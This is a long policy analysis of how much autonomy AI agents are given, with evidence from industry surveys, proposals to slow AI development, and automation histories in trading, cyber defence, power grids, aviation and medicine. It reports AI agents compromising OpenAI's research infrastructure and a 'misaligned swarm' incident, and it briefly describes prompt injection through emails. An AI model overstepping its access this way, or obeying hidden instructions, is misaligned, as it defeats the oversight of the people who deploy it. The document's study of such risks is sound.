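OpenAI narrowed what its agents could do after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down the service in which it trained them, which it restored with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release.

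On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI responded by requiring staff to run it in more secure research environments. In this case, at least in the short run, greater capability led to tighter limits, contrary to the general tendency for autonomy to rise with capability.

The restrictions affected Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, much more than research as a whole. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power in the workloads it analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Also in August, OpenAI's researchers as a group relied on agents more than ever, and experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI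 began counting in January 2025.

These figures cover the computing power OpenAI used for training. A better test would be the number of permissions agents held in researchers' daily work before and after the incidents, which the September report does not give.

### Proposals to slow the loop

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

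In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

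In November, Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company. These measures would address some of the gaps that Kwon and Casper found. The legislation would also require a company that had built a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

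The effect of such a wait depends on how quickly models follow one another. Suppose a company starts work on its next model as soon as it finishes the last. The table shows how much of that work the company could use its newest model for.

| Length of the wait | New model every 120 days | New model every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 88% | 77% |
| 60 days | 50% | None |
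| 90 days | 25% | None |

A fixed wait therefore slows development only a little when the pace is already slow and a great deal when it is very fast, as a sensible speed limit should. However, the company could still use its previous model during the wait. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that researchers would quickly switch to that model, so the wait would remove only the extra speed that the newest one provides.

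The wait would also do little to limit autonomy, because it would widen the deployment overhang for only two or three months. Evaluators could use that time to find problems, and under Amodei's outline the government could block risky training. Without a power like that, the company could still give the model the same role in research once the wait ended.

Anthropic has started to apply to itself a milder version of the wait Amodei wants in law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a wait of 14 days and a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. The voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law, as the competition argument would predict. Amodei thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for such a practice, those companies become much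 more interested in adopting it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself. That worry is reasonable for audits and embedded evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It applies less to the waiting period, because a rule that holds back much stronger models hurts the leading company most.

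In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project considers the plan a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States does not lead China by many years, so it could not slow down for that long without an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

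Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He supports seeking a safety agreement with China, so the disagreement is mostly about how long learning to make such systems safe will take. If a few months of extra testing per model are enough, a speed limit could work within one country. If it takes many years, a 90-day wait would delay the handover of AI research to AI without making it much safer.

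## Surveys of organisations that deploy AI agents

Most organisations that use AI agents do not build the underlying models, and few publish records of what their agents do. Outsiders learn what the agents are allowed to do largely by surveying managers and technical staff. These surveys cover hospitals, banks and retailers as well as software firms, but their headline figures seem to contradict one another.

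Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of IT and security decision-makers let AI do things that would have required human approval a year earlier. But in a survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software, 77% of respondents said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*). If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 47% would have given both answers.

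In another survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, more than half of respondents said their AI could act without routine review (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But in a 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes (Fortune, 2025). In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 56% of enterprises trusted agents to make changes to production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers rely on (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

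### What each survey asked

| What respondents said | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| They let AI do things on its own that a person would have had to approve a year earlier | 70% | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers |
| Their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval | 77% | IT managers and technology leaders |
| Their team's AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue |
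| They fully trust agents to run core business processes alone | 6% | 603 business and technology leaders |
| Their organisation lets agents make certain production changes after automated tests alone, or is building towards this within a year | 56% | Those among 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members whose organisations deploy autonomous agents |

One company could hold the majority view on every row. Suppose a retailer lets an agent reset passwords and restart crashed servers, both of which needed a manager's approval last year. By next summer it plans to let the agent update product pages after automatic tests. It still wants a person to approve anything that could take down its checkout, and it would never let an agent run its whole supply chain.

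The 70% figure is the most direct evidence on whether autonomy rises with capability, because the question was about a change over time. However, a company could answer yes after permitting a single new action, even if it tightened other permissions in the same year. Far fewer respondents to that survey, roughly three in ten, would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

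Vanson Bourne asked about several kinds of software, and 56% said robotic process automation, which repeats fixed steps, could act without routine review or approval, compared with 54% for tools that generate text or code. Companies ran fixed routines unattended long before language models existed, so the 56% is weak evidence of how they respond to better AI.

Dynatrace, another monitoring company, reports that a person verifies 69% of agents' decisions. Because this figure counts decisions rather than companies, it doesn't show how many companies allow unreviewed action. If every company let its agents make 31% of decisions unchecked, the figure would still be 69%.

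Answers also depend on the respondent's job. Darktrace, which sells AI security software, asked how much autonomy AI has in respondents' security operations centres. Of all respondents, 14% said it could act independently, compared with 18% of executives, and 70% said it could act with human approval. Riverbed likewise found that technical specialists favour supervision more than business and IT leaders do. Specialists may know more about what the agents are allowed to do, or they may be protecting their role.

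The highest figures come from questions about what people would accept. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change production systems on their own with the right safeguards, and that 59.5% say their organisations already run agents autonomously in production. Cisco (2026) reports that 80% of 1,396 respondents favour high or full autonomy on production networks, but only 24% favour full autonomy with no human oversight. The respondents' conditions include approval gates, so some of what Cisco calls high autonomy may still require human approval.

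The gap between plans and practice is wider still. Ninety per cent of Riverbed's respondents want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but Pogorelec reports that only 19% of their IT operations are automated today. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, reports that the same survey found one in five *organisations* runs automated IT operations, which is a different result. Kobie also says the 77% do not want to let AI decide without approval, whereas Pogorelec says they hesitate to, and small differences in wording like these can make a survey seem to support either side.

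### A sharp fall between July and August

In July, 75% of VentureBeat's respondents with autonomous agents let them make some production changes without review or were building towards it. In August, the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% between the two months.

Chance differences between the samples are unlikely to explain this. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). If 84% of their organisations used autonomous agents, as in August, VentureBeat was comparing about 91 people with about 118. Two random samples of those sizes from an unchanged population would differ by 19 points or more only about once in 200 tries. But journalists tend to report the biggest change they find, and if a survey has 40 unrelated questions, there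 is about an 18% chance that at least one will show a change that rare by luck.

The bigger problem is that both samples consisted of people who chose to take part, and different people may have done so each month. The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% between July and August. Few products nearly double their share of companies in a month, so the August respondents probably differed from the July ones in ways that could also affect their views on autonomy.

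VentureBeat checked one such difference. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample, up from 44% in July. In July, these buyers were more willing than others to drop human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. But the share of buyers willing to drop it fell from 88% to 61%. The higher proportion of buyers therefore can't explain the overall fall, although a change in something else, such as industry, still could.

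VentureBeat's earlier survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), helps to show what changed. It has June results for 157 respondents, apparently including those without autonomous agents. Plumb also gives August figures for all respondents, with or without such agents.

| Share of all respondents | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed production changes | 34% | 27% |
| Are building towards this within a year | 33% | 20% |
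| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The seven-point drop in current practice could easily be due to chance, even if both samples were random. The 13-point drop in plans is harder to explain by chance. So if opinion did shift over the summer, companies seem mostly to have shelved plans to give agents more autonomy, with little sign that they reduced the autonomy agents already had.

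Models did not get weaker that summer, so a real fall would show that something besides capability affects how much autonomy deployers want to grant. The review threshold is consistent with this, because a manager acts on a *believed* error rate. News of misbehaving agents, such as OpenAI's that summer, could raise the believed rate while the true rate stays the same or falls. VentureBeat's data don't identify the cause, but it can't have been Amodei's call for a slowdown, which came in September. Such a fall would have to last for years while models improved to count against the claim that autonomy and capability rise together.

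Bad experiences with agents don't necessarily make a company more cautious. Renascence reports that in July, companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers were moving faster than others to remove people from deployment decisions. This may be because the companies that use agents most have both more failures and more to gain from dropping review.

### Why organisations hold back

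In a June survey by VentureBeat, only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated tests of agents. When asked what most reduced their trust, 29% gave the most common answer, that results matched real-world outcomes poorly. Another 21% named bias or inconsistency, and 18% said they couldn't see the reasons for a test's result. Half of the organisations had released an AI feature in the past year that passed its tests and then failed a customer.

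Other surveys suggest that organisations have trouble monitoring what their agents do. In Riverbed's survey, 51% of respondents lacked enough oversight of how well their agents perform. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Among Dynatrace's respondents, 51% named monitoring agents at scale as a barrier, and 45% named deciding when an agent needs human approval.

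Better models would help with some of these complaints. An agent that made no mistakes would not fail customers, even if it were poorly tested. But a company that can't measure its agents' error rate won't know that a new model has lowered it, so it may keep its reviewers. Better tests and audit logs could then let companies give agents more autonomy without any improvement in the model, as ExxonMobil expects with its drilling-data system.

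In the survey with the 98% figure, published by the consultancy Caylent, 83% of respondents rated stronger guardrails as at least as important as model intelligence for speeding up the adoption of agents (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). The 83% includes people who rated the two equally, so the article's conclusion that companies are waiting for better control systems and not for smarter models doesn't follow. If 60% rated them equally and 23% put guardrails first, most respondents would still think better models matter just as much.

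Some obstacles would remain even with excellent models and complete logs. Security and compliance concerns top Riverbed's list of obstacles, which also includes skills gaps and resistance to change. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. An audit log can show which agent issued a refund, but someone still has to decide which manager is responsible for it.

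Buyers may also want to watch an agent work before they trust it. In *Buyers Want AI That Acts*, a survey of 118 buyers by the software review site G2, 83% wanted transparency, validation and security before letting AI act, and 55% wanted gradual proof with a human in the loop. For the 55%, human review is partly a trial period. A better model might shorten the trial, but buyers could also restart it with each new model.

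Organisations that intend to limit their agents' autonomy may not succeed. In the survey Zorz describes, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Forty-five per cent of Vanson Bourne's respondents believe their people use AI output without checking it. Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing code, found that 74% of organisations were confident their tests would catch a serious failure, but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocks every bad release. Agents may therefore do more unchecked than their formal permissions suggest.

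### Who pays for the answers

Most of these surveys come from companies whose sales could benefit from the findings. Riverbed and Dynatrace sell monitoring, and both found that customers don't have enough of it. Workato, which sells automation, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey. Connext Global, which supplies companies with remote staff, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight* reports that 64% of them expected the need for human review to increase.

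A sponsor can skew a survey without inventing any data. A company that sells oversight tools benefits if its survey shows that customers want autonomous agents and can't yet control them. It can choose questions that bring out both points and leave a dull result unpublished. We should therefore expect vendors to report great ambition and weak oversight even if most customers were content with what they had. Answers that go against a sponsor's interest deserve more weight. In a survey that an automation company helped to fund, for example, only 6% of respondents said they fully trust agents with core processes.

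A more informative survey would ask the same organisations every year which of ten specific actions, such as issuing a $100 refund or changing a firewall rule, their agents may take without approval. It would also record which models they use, so that researchers could compare organisations that upgraded with those that did not. VentureBeat comes closest by repeating its question, but a different group of people answers each time.

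## Automation in finance, cyber defence and power supply

Organisations in finance, computer security and electricity have let machines act without step-by-step approval for years or decades, mostly without modern AI. A retailer can withdraw an AI agent's permission to issue refunds within a week, but a stock exchange would find it much harder to return to matching orders by hand, because brokers, pension funds and other exchanges have built their own systems around machines that respond in under a second.

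### From the trading floor to algorithms

For most of the 20th century, people traded shares in New York face to face. A specialist, the trader responsible for a particular stock, matched buyers with sellers and had a duty to keep its price from jumping. Electronic markets gradually took over. In 1997 the Chicago exchange CME launched the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. It trades only electronically, and nobody has a duty to keep buying when others stop.

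In January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange took about ten seconds to execute a small order and handled 79% of the trading in its own listed stocks. By October 2009, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, it took 0.7 seconds but handled only 25%, because faster electronic rivals had taken much of its business. At that speed, adding two seconds for a person to approve an order would make it take almost four times as long. Besides competition, regulation pushed the exchange to automate, because a rule that took effect in 2007 protected only those price quotes that a machine could execute immediately.

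### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Markets were already volatile that afternoon when a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:40 | Buyers' standing orders for the E-mini are down to about 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:45:28 | Only about 1,000 are left, and CME's computers automatically stop trading for five seconds |
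| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then recovers |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Most of this sequence comes from a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. The fund had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

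The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who buy and resell within the day never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them. If nobody else had bought, the program's sales would have reached that total in just over two minutes.

Some people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports SEC staff's finding that seventeen such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the value of share trading that day, about their usual proportion. The firms sold as prices fell but did not seem to have started the fall. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades, which the SEC found in 286 securities.

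People on a trading floor would not necessarily have prevented a crash. Specialists were at work there when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, although computer programs generated some of the selling. Automation changed how fast a crash could happen. In 2010 prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, which left people little time to work out what was going on.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

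Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) traces the error to a software update. Knight had installed new code on the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had previously activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 had moved the counter that stopped it when an order was complete. On the eighth server, the switch therefore activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders that had already been filled. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a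 second.

People were supervising the system. Senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

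Knight had humans on the loop, but they could not understand the problem fast enough to stop it. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server. That check might have taken a few minutes, whereas one reviewer spending a second on each trade would have needed 46 days of continuous work.

### Limits and halts instead of approval

Regulators and exchanges did not bring back human approval of each trade after either event. After the Flash Crash, exchanges began automatically pausing trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and soon extended the rule to about 1,000 large companies. They later added price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent price. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief automatic pauses like its own in other markets.

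In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders, and orders above a preset financial limit, before they reach the market. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight broke this rule and paid $12 million to settle what was, according to the SEC (2013), the first case brought under it. Knight already had software that shut down some of its other trading strategies when their losses reached a limit, so it could have complied without inventing anything new.

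These rules limit what a trading system may do but let it act alone within those limits. People choose the limits, test new code and investigate after a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the same kind of control for AI. But automatic halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, they paused trading almost 1,300 times, and investors struggled to price funds whose shares repeatedly stopped and resumed trading.

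Knight lost its independence as a result of the failure when its parent company merged with GETCO, a large high-frequency trader, in July 2013. A firm with poor controls therefore suffered in the market, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but its business went to another highly automated firm.

### Cyber defence

In computer security, defenders have to match the speed of attackers. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* cites a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attackers with AI can scout a target and find its weaknesses in minutes, which used to take weeks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that in November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner,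 2026) reports that the US cyber agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, recommends that software automatically revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines at once, and that security staff review the activity afterwards. But it also says that any internal system that reads untrusted material, such as emails or invoices, must be unable to make payments, change records or alter settings without human validation. An attacker could trick such a system by hiding instructions in an email.

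A simple calculation shows why a defender might automate one action and not another. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, D the extra damage an attacker does while the defender waits for approval, and O the cost of disrupting a healthy system. If a human reviewer would always judge the alarm correctly, acting at once pays when

q × D > (1 − q) × O.

With made-up costs, the thresholds are:

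| Action | O | D | Act at once if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Isolate a laptop, faster attacker | $200 | $500,000 | 0.04% |
| Shut down an online shop | $1 million | $500,000 | 67% |
| Shut down an online shop, faster attacker | $1 million | $5 million | 17% |

The defender's software is equally good in every row. A more capable *attacker* is enough to justify more autonomy, so defenders could grant it even while their own systems still made many mistakes. In the review threshold, by contrast, a deployer grants more autonomy because its own AI has become more reliable.

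Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), is that an attacker's software can easily check whether a break-in worked, while a defender often has no such signal. Another is that defenders act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders should start with low-risk uses such as summarising reports.

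On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused an outage of this kind when it automatically sent its customers a faulty update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them. These changes returned some decisions to people, but the software still blocks suspected attacks without human approval.

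The FBI and Chismon disagree less than they seem to. Isolating a laptop is easy to reverse, and the NCSC itself tells defenders to consider an action's reversibility, reach, impact and predictability, as well as how critical the system is. They differ more on timing, as the FBI wants automatic containment now, whereas Chismon considers AI agents too unreliable for defence today. Yet the NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that these agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

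Few security teams seem to give AI that much freedom. Most respondents to Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) said their AI needed a person's approval to act, although 87% were seeing more AI-driven threats. Counting actions instead of teams would show much more automation in general, because spam filters and antivirus programs have blocked messages and files without approval for decades.

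Defenders can also reduce their need for speed by fixing familiar weaknesses. The NCSC says that AI-assisted attackers have been exploiting such weaknesses, including forgotten keys, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. An organisation that removes a forgotten key does not need an agent that can respond to its theft in ten seconds. Fixing familiar weaknesses will help less if attackers start finding ones that nobody knew about.

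### Power supply

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. If the readings suggest a fault, such as a tree touching the wire, the relay opens a circuit breaker and cuts off the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Utilities have used relays for more than a century, and the early ones were electromechanical devices with almost no capability. Utilities still gave them complete autonomy over this one action, because a person would have been too slow and operators could usually switch a line back on after a false alarm.

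Dispatch, the process of deciding which power plants run and how much they produce, uses far more capable software than a relay does, yet people keep more control over it. Computers adjust some plants every few seconds, and in US electricity markets they recalculate the cheapest schedule about every five minutes. Control-room operators watch the results, can override them and decide what to do in emergencies that leave minutes to think. If the grid's frequency falls too fast for operators to respond, relays automatically cut off groups of customers. The time available and the scope of the action explain how grid work is divided between people and machines much better than capability does.

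Relays can also turn a local problem into a regional one. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed unnoticed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators missed the loss of several lines. Shortly after 4 p.m., a relay disconnected a major line that was overloaded but had no fault, and within minutes a chain of further disconnections had left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. As in finance, regulators let the machines keep acting automatically but changed their limits, setting rules on how much load a line must be able to carry before its relays disconnect it.

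Grid operators have begun using newer AI for tasks that don't directly control the grid. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest US grid, announced it would work with Google on AI to help process applications from new power plants. California's grid operator planned a trial of generative AI to analyse outage reports. Under the FBI's advice, a tool of that kind should not change grid settings without a person's validation if it reads untrusted reports from outside.

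Industrial controllers are another automated part of the power system. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which energy and water companies use to run pumps and monitor processes. The agencies warned that a compromised controller could also affect other systems connected to it (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). A utility that can still run its equipment by hand has an alternative if it no longer trusts the controller.

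### How dependence builds up

Suppose a bank has 20 employees who each check 100 payments a day, or 2,000 in total. It gives this work to software that approves payments instantly. Customers like this, shops start shipping goods the moment they are paid, and volume grows to 40,000 payments a day. The bank moves 15 of the 20 employees to other jobs, and the remaining five get out of practice.

If the bank now loses confidence in the software, it needs 400 trained people to replace it. Its five remaining checkers would take 80 days to get through one day's payments, even at their old speed, and shops that relied on instant approval would lose sales. In the first week, the bank might have switched the software off over a fault that threatened to cost $1 million. A few years later, it would probably keep the software running and try to repair it, even if the software had not improved.

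Dependence can therefore keep autonomy high even when capability stops improving. It may also make a deployer's first grant of autonomy permanent without anyone deciding that it should be, even though the grant looks easy to reverse.

The Flash Crash shows what can happen when firms withdraw automated systems that others rely on. Berman reports that many trading firms had automatic pauses triggered by large price moves or losses, and that others stopped because they did not trust their data. Each firm had good reason to be careful, but the pauses came at different times, so the remaining sellers found hardly any buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. CME's five-second halt had the opposite effect in the E-mini because it stopped everyone at once, let traders submit new orders during the pause and reopened the market with an auction.

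A deployer can withdraw a machine more easily if another machine can take over. When a software fault halted the New York Stock Exchange for more than three hours on 8 July 2015, investors kept trading its stocks on other electronic exchanges. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted Astra, its researchers shifted most of the computing power to other models. In both cases, little of the work went back to people. The New York Stock Exchange also managed without its floor traders for about two months in 2020, when it sent them home and trading continued on its computers.

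Three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine returned to manual control after a cyberattack on 23 December 2015. Hackers took over their control computers and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They then ran parts of their networks manually for months.

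The Ukrainian power companies could switch to manual operation because they still had crews who knew the equipment, switches that a person could operate, and enough time for crews to drive to the substations. A distributor that had dismissed its crews, or installed breakers that only a computer could close, would have had a much longer blackout. The Ukrainian control computers mostly carried out operators' commands, so the crews were replacing remote control rather than a machine that made its own decisions. No crew could have taken over from the protective relays, which have to act in a fraction of a second.

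## Transport and medicine: caps and staged release

Some caps on autonomy have lasted for decades, while others have been removed. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, yet they still carry two pilots. In the same period, attendants disappeared from nearly all lifts, and dozens of metro lines began running trains without drivers. Power companies let relays act alone because nobody can react in a tenth of a second, whereas the crew of an airliner in trouble often has minutes to think.

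### Two pilots in an aircraft that can land itself

A long-haul airliner in the 1940s might have had two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the end of the 1980s, automation had reduced the crew needed to fly a new airliner to two pilots, and the minimum has stayed at two although the technology has kept improving. FLYER, an aviation magazine, describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands just above the controls.

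Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two hours or more in mid-flight while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as today's flights. Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025) that nobody could currently demonstrate that it was.

A lone pilot has nobody to check their decisions. In a simulator experiment, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. A lone pilot may also fall ill. In an earlier simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice when a pilot did. Sensors that track a pilot's eyes or heart detect illness less accurately than a colleague does, and software that looks for odd control inputs can miss it during a long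 cruise that requires no inputs.

Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. In one experiment, most pilots found it hard to keep to the waiting period before the woken pilot could help. The lone pilot also has to stay in the seat, and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

These findings don't show that the proposal is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of some planned systems, and crews in one experiment handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken early. But the manufacturers had to prove equal safety, so missing evidence counted against them. According to the study, the financial benefit would also probably be small unless regulators let pilots work longer shifts, and airlines would have to pay for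 new equipment and training.

EASA accepted the conclusion and decided that new cockpit technology must first prove its benefits on flights with two pilots. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes the agency as calling single-pilot operations "not foreseeable in the next decade". Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was working towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit, so machines may still take on more of the flying while both pilots stay.

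The US regulator, the FAA, tightened a related rule that month. For 40 years, an exemption had let pilots fly some Cessna Citation business jets alone. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) says it covered roughly 1,250 aircraft. The FAA withdrew the exemption because of safety concerns and widespread failure to follow its conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). The dispute was over how people used the permission, and the aircraft had not become less capable.

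### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists did. US regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. Yet in 2025 US training programmes offered a record number of places for new radiologists, more than 1,200, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies.

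Caution is only part of the explanation. A study at hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scans a patient needs. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans. If AI cuts the reading time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rises by 40%, total reading time rises by 12%.

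Most of the tools also do a single task, such as looking for signs of a stroke, whereas a radiologist looks for anything that might be wrong. Regulators have allowed more autonomy where the question is narrow. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist examining the image.

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, AI sorted the images by risk, and most went to only one radiologist. This cut the reading work by 44%, and screening with AI found at least as many cancers as standard screening. AI could take over a second person's work more easily here than in a cockpit, partly because the remaining images can wait if a radiologist falls ill.

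### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, sedated patients for colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored their breathing and oxygen, prompted them to squeeze a handle, and cut the dose if they responded too slowly. It cost roughly $150 per procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost several hundred dollars or more. The FDA rejected it in 2010 but approved it in 2013 for healthy adults.

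Anaesthetists had opposed Sedasys, and the FDA required an anaesthetist to be immediately available wherever a hospital used it, which reduced the saving. Suppose an anaesthetist costs $600 per patient and the machine costs $150. Replacing the anaesthetist saves $450, but keeping one on call for every three machines adds $200 per patient and reduces the saving to $250. Sedasys could also provide only light or moderate sedation, and many doctors preferred to sedate patients more deeply.

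Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because too few hospitals bought it. The regulator had approved the machine, so a regulatory veto can't fully explain why people kept the job. The case fits the view of AI as a normal technology, in which buyers can reject a machine that regulators have approved.

### Lifts and metro lines

Lifts that passengers could operate with push buttons were available by about 1900, but large buildings kept their operators for another half-century. Some passengers were afraid to ride alone. Operators in busy office towers also did work that early machines couldn't, such as coordinating several lifts during the morning rush.

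In 1945, lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike and disrupted much of the city's office work for several days. The strike gave building owners another reason to automate, and better control systems soon made automatic lifts practical in tall buildings. In 1950, an office tower in Dallas opened with lifts that needed no operators. Manufacturers reassured passengers with emergency telephones and stop buttons.

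Lift operators had largely disappeared a few decades later, but few other occupations have. The economist James Bessen looked at about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only this one.

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, but each still has an operator, who closes the doors and starts the train. Lille opened a fully driverless line in 1983, and Paris opened one in 1998. Paris later converted Line 1, which had used drivers for more than a century. By 2018, more than 60 lines around the world ran without drivers.

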